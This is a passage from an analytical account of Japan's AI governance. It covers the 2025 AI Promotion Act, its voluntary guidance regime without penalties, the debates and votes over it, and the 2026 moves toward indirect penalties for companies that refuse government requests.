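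Kobayashi's reasoning could be used to argue for or against the proposal. Anyone who dislikes rules that outlast their purpose has good reason to worry about a law that singles out models by their number of parameters, because smaller models keep getting better. But the drafters wanted to fix the aims in law and let industry update the methods, which is close to Kobayashi's habit of asking what a rule protects and then looking for another way to protect it. They cited Japan's platform law as an example of this approach, though, and didn't mention him.

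The two tasks overlap when a ministry has to decide whether AI can take over an inspection. The concept paper's duty to publish a model's limits would have helped a little, but the land ministry couldn't judge from a developer's general test results how well the model could inspect a levee.

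## Promotion or regulation: the dispute over the 2025 AI Promotion Act

In May 2024, a month after the LDP team's second white paper, the government also seemed to be heading towards binding rules for the largest AI developers. *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), by the government's AI strategy team, discussed when hard law should apply and devoted a section to developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. CSIS took this paper and the LDP's concept paper as strong signals that Japan would regulate large foundation models. A year later, the Diet passed a law with no binding rules for the largest developers and no penalties.

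### How the study group changed course

The government set up an AI study group in July 2024 under Yutaka Matsuo, who had been a witness at the LDP team's hearings. The group met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, according to the official summary, *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025). The group approved a draft in December and published the final version, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), or "interim report", on 4 February 2025.

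The group was concerned that many people in Japan were uneasy about AI and that the country was developing and using less of it than others. It proposed handling most risks through existing laws. Regulators of medical devices and self-driving cars, for example, would deal with AI in those products and adjust their rules as needed. For other AI, including large general-purpose models, the government would write guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, encourage companies to follow them and investigate malicious cases. A new law would let the government collect information about serious incidents but would include no sanctions.

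The group also rejected regulating only large foundation models, arguing that any future rules should depend on actual risk, whatever the model's size. This is a good objection to a threshold based on parameters, since a small image generator can seriously harm someone. It is a weaker objection to binding duties in general, because a law can also define its targets by what a model can do.

Hiroki Habuka, who wrote the CSIS analysis, added two political reasons. The LDP's loss of its majority had made ambitious laws harder to pass, and Donald Trump repealed the Biden administration's order on AI on his first day back in office. The repeal can't explain the draft, which the study group had approved more than three weeks earlier, but Trump's election in November might. The lost majority is also a plausible reason, although the largest opposition party later voted for the bill and there is no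 sign that it would have rejected a stricter one.

The members approved the draft without objection on 26 December 2024, at a half-hour meeting in the prime minister's office. 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) records their remarks without naming them. One member wanted strict legal rules against AI-assisted fraud, while another praised the draft for considering business. Matsuo said the plan went beyond a choice between hard and soft law because it would give the state some power to investigate. Prime Minister Ishiba then told Kiuchi to prepare a bill with help from Taira and other ministers.

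The public had four weeks to comment, and the government received 4,557 comments, according to *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). Of these, 340 came from 38 organisations, including newspaper publishers and music rights holders. The rest came from 1,868 individuals, who sent more than two each on average, so the total is a poor measure of public opinion.

### What the Act does

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. It took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act. Its purpose under Article 1 is to promote the development and use of AI to improve people's lives and the economy. In the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), the basic principles also mention industrial competitiveness and national security. One paragraph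 covers the risks that improper use of AI can help criminals, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and requires measures such as transparency in response.

Much of the Act is about how the government organises itself. It creates an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister belongs to. The headquarters drafts a Basic Plan for the cabinet, which adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, a guide by the law firm White & Case, reports that the draft AI budget for the following fiscal year was 502.7 billion yen, with 455.9 billion for strengthening AI development and 1.1 billion for governance. The gap shows that the government puts development ahead of governance, but it exaggerates by how much, because writing guidelines costs far less than training models.

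Article 7 covers companies that develop AI, sell it or use it in their business. They are to try to become more efficient and create new industries through active use of AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Cooperation is a legal duty, but the Act sets no penalty for breaching it.

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms, which it did in December 2025. Article 16 gives the government the power to investigate, under which it collects information on AI, analyses cases in which improper use has harmed people's rights, and considers how to respond. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". A supplementary clause requires the government to review the Act as circumstances change and to act on the results if needed.

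### If a company ignores the officials

Suppose a company abroad runs an image generator, and teenagers in Japan use it to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Under Article 16, the Cabinet Office can collect complaints and ask the company what filters it uses and why they fail. It can also advise the company to block such requests and warn schools and parents. Under Article 25, the headquarters can ask the company for cooperation if it finds this particularly necessary. The December 2025 guidelines include overseas businesses, so the company is not exempt because it is foreign.

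If the company doesn't reply, the Act gives the officials few other options. They can't fine it, search its offices or order it to switch the generator off. They could probably treat naming it publicly as one of the "other necessary measures", but that phrase is a weak basis for a punishment the Act never mentions.

They would then have to rely on other laws, which let the police pursue people who spread the pictures and let victims sue. These laws work best against identifiable users in Japan and do much less about a company whose product can keep making such pictures.

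Lawmakers knew about this gap. On 27 May 2025, the upper house's Cabinet Committee attached a 20-item supplementary resolution to the bill. The committee asked the government to enforce existing laws strictly against deepfake pornography, especially of children, and to make it easier for victims to file complaints. It also asked for a study of effective measures against overseas companies and companies that ignore guidance. But it also asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid overburdening the companies they investigate.

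### The government's case and its figures

The government's best argument was that Japan had more to lose from using too little AI than from regulating it too lightly. Its overview of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要* (2025), cites Stanford University's AI Index for private investment in 2023. Japan came 12th with about $0.7 billion, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. The overview also includes these survey results:

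| | Japan | United States | China | Germany | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% | Communications ministry, 2024 white paper |
| Companies that use generative AI for work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% | Communications ministry, 2024 white paper |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% | KPMG, 2023 |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% | KPMG, 2023 |

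The overview gives no sample sizes or question wording, so "needs regulation" could mean anything from a labelling rule to a ban. The KPMG study was two years old when the Diet debated the bill.

The figures show that Japan was behind, but not that binding rules would have made this worse. Japan attracted little investment in 2023 even though it had no general AI law. The figures also don't clearly support the idea that people use AI more when they trust the rules, since Americans had less confidence in their rules than Germans did yet used generative AI more. The public's wish for regulation supports the critics' case at least as much as the government's.

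The argument for relying on existing laws is stronger. At the December meeting, one member gave the example of software marketed as able to read job applicants' emotions from their faces. Researchers doubt that it works, and the EU has banned most uses of such tools at work. The member wanted ministries to check first whether companies using AI in hiring were breaking existing laws, and to write new rules only where they found a gap. This can help people sooner than a new statute, provided that a ministry does the checking. The member complained that some ministries showed little interest.

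### The case for binding duties

The member who wanted strict rules against fraud described deepfake videos that lure people into fake investments, and online shops that take the money and send nothing. The people running these scams won't follow a voluntary guideline. But fraud is already a crime, so these examples are a stronger argument for better enforcement than for new duties on AI developers.

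A better argument for binding duties is that a voluntary system can favor companies that obey the law but refuse to cooperate. Habuka found the light approach reasonable, but he warned that a company that answered the government's questions might be criticized for what it disclosed, while one that refused would escape scrutiny. A penalty for refusing to answer would remove that advantage without restricting how companies build their models.

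When lawmakers raised the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose output had described the disputed Senkaku Islands as Chinese territory, Ishiba said the planned law would allow the government to start with guidance and go further if that proved insufficient. The Act doesn't specify what those further steps would be.

### The votes against

The lower house's Cabinet Committee approved the bill on 18 April 2025. The LDP, Komeito, the Constitutional Democratic Party and Nippon Ishin voted for it, and the Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against. *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), published by Japan Press Weekly, a news service sympathetic to the Communists, reports the Communists' argument but gives no reasons for Reiwa's vote.

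The Communist lawmaker Tetsuya Shiokawa objected to military AI. He pointed out that the bill described AI as important for national security, and that Japan and the United States had agreed in December 2023 to research AI for drones that would fly alongside fighter jets. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had since presented a concept for a drone of this kind that could carry weapons. A defence official answered that the drone's capabilities were still undecided, and Kiuchi said the government did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons.

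Shiokawa replied that full autonomy wasn't the only problem. He had a point, because a drone that picks its own targets after rough instructions from a person may not count as fully autonomous, so Kiuchi's assurance might not cover it. But rejecting the bill wouldn't have stopped the drone research, which had begun without it. The link Shiokawa saw between promoting AI and using it in weapons became more visible later. According to White & Case, the government's draft AI budget for 2026 included research on unmanned combat vehicles in the same category as AI for job centres.

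The upper house committee took a broader view of safety in its resolution. In the first item, it asked the government to promote research on "AI alignment", which it defined as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. It also asked the government to consider regulation, graded by risk, if new dangers appear that existing laws and guidelines can't handle. The resolution doesn't bind the government and names no budget, institution or deadline.

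It is unclear what Kobayashi thought of the bill or of AI risk. He is not among the ministers and officials named in the December 2024 minutes, and Japan Press Weekly doesn't mention him in its report on the committee debate. A vote for the bill would be weak evidence of his views, given the LDP's party discipline.

### Guidance without penalties

The LDP was already asking for more before the Act was a year old. On 19 December 2025, its AI subcommittee published an urgent proposal on the AI Safety Institute (2025). It wanted the institute to double its staff from 30 to 60, pay experts more than civil servants earn, and test the most advanced models before release at their developers' request. Cooperation would remain voluntary, since developers would still choose whether to submit a model. The proposal addressed a separate problem that fines can't fix, which is that officials need someone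 who can tell whether a company's explanation of its safeguards is true.

By April 2026 the subcommittee wanted the government to study penalties for companies that ignored its requests. Asia Today's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026) connects the proposal to overseas services that had produced images and videos resembling anime and manga characters. The party wanted such companies to explain their safeguards, their training data and what they had done to correct the problem.

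The English edition of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) followed in May. It recommends that the Cabinet Office examine measures, "including penalties", against operators that refuse Article 16 requests in bad faith. The party feared that in an emergency Japan would have less information than the United States, Europe and China, which have broader powers to demand it. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026) summarises this as possible fines, but the recommendation doesn't specify the type of penalty.

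The party saw some value in guidance. Its white paper mentions cases in which foreign companies improved their services to some extent after requests from the government or the LDP. It also describes the 2024 concept paper as the foundation of the Act, which overstates the link, since the Act has none of that paper's enforceable duties. In the same paragraph of the white paper, the party asks the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of especially important AI should have to report on their safety arrangements.

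The government moved more slowly. In mid-2026, it promised in a draft of its second Basic Plan, *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), to use Article 16 more nimbly and to keep reviewing the Act. It also acknowledged that Japan's gap with growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened up to 2025. The Act had been fully in force for only four months of that year, so the wider gap is weak evidence of the Act's effect, but the government couldn't yet claim that the light approach had helped Japan catch up.

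The clearest evidence came on 18 November 2026, when a Cabinet Office working group reviewing the Act wrote in an outline that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16, as 日本時事新聞 reported. The group didn't name the companies or the investigations, so the refusals may have concerned anything from a routine questionnaire to a serious incident. It was also arguing for new powers, which gave it a reason to mention failures. Even so, supporters of binding duties had predicted this. Guidance seems to work on some companies but not others, and the government has had no way to compel the rest.

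The working group proposed to require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The state would be able to demand reports, recommend changes and issue orders. The penalties would be "indirect", meaning that a company would be punished only for defying the state's demands, not for a poor safety measure in itself. The group still considered it inappropriate to regulate the development and use of AI as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promotion.

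The companies the group consulted disagreed about how far regulation should go. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including a requirement to report serious incidents. Google asked the government to avoid imposing duties before release and to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that domestic companies would bear the burden if the rules did not reach foreign services. The outline would cover foreign services once their use in Japan reached a certain level.

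On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Akihisa Shiozaki, formerly secretary-general of the LDP's AI project team, spoke at a working group meeting that day as a state minister in the Cabinet Office. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), published on a small technology news site, puts the maximum penalties at 100 million yen (about $628,000) and a year in prison. The outline of 18 November contained no amounts, so these figures may well change. That fine would be lower than California's maximum of $1 million and far below the EU's, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide sales.

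The government has not yet submitted the bill to the Diet. If the bill follows the working group's outline, it will cover AI that could cause major disruption, for instance through cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Deepfakes and copyright would stay under existing laws and guidelines, although they prompted much of the LDP's demand for penalties in April. A company that ran only an image generator could probably still ignore the Cabinet Office without being fined.
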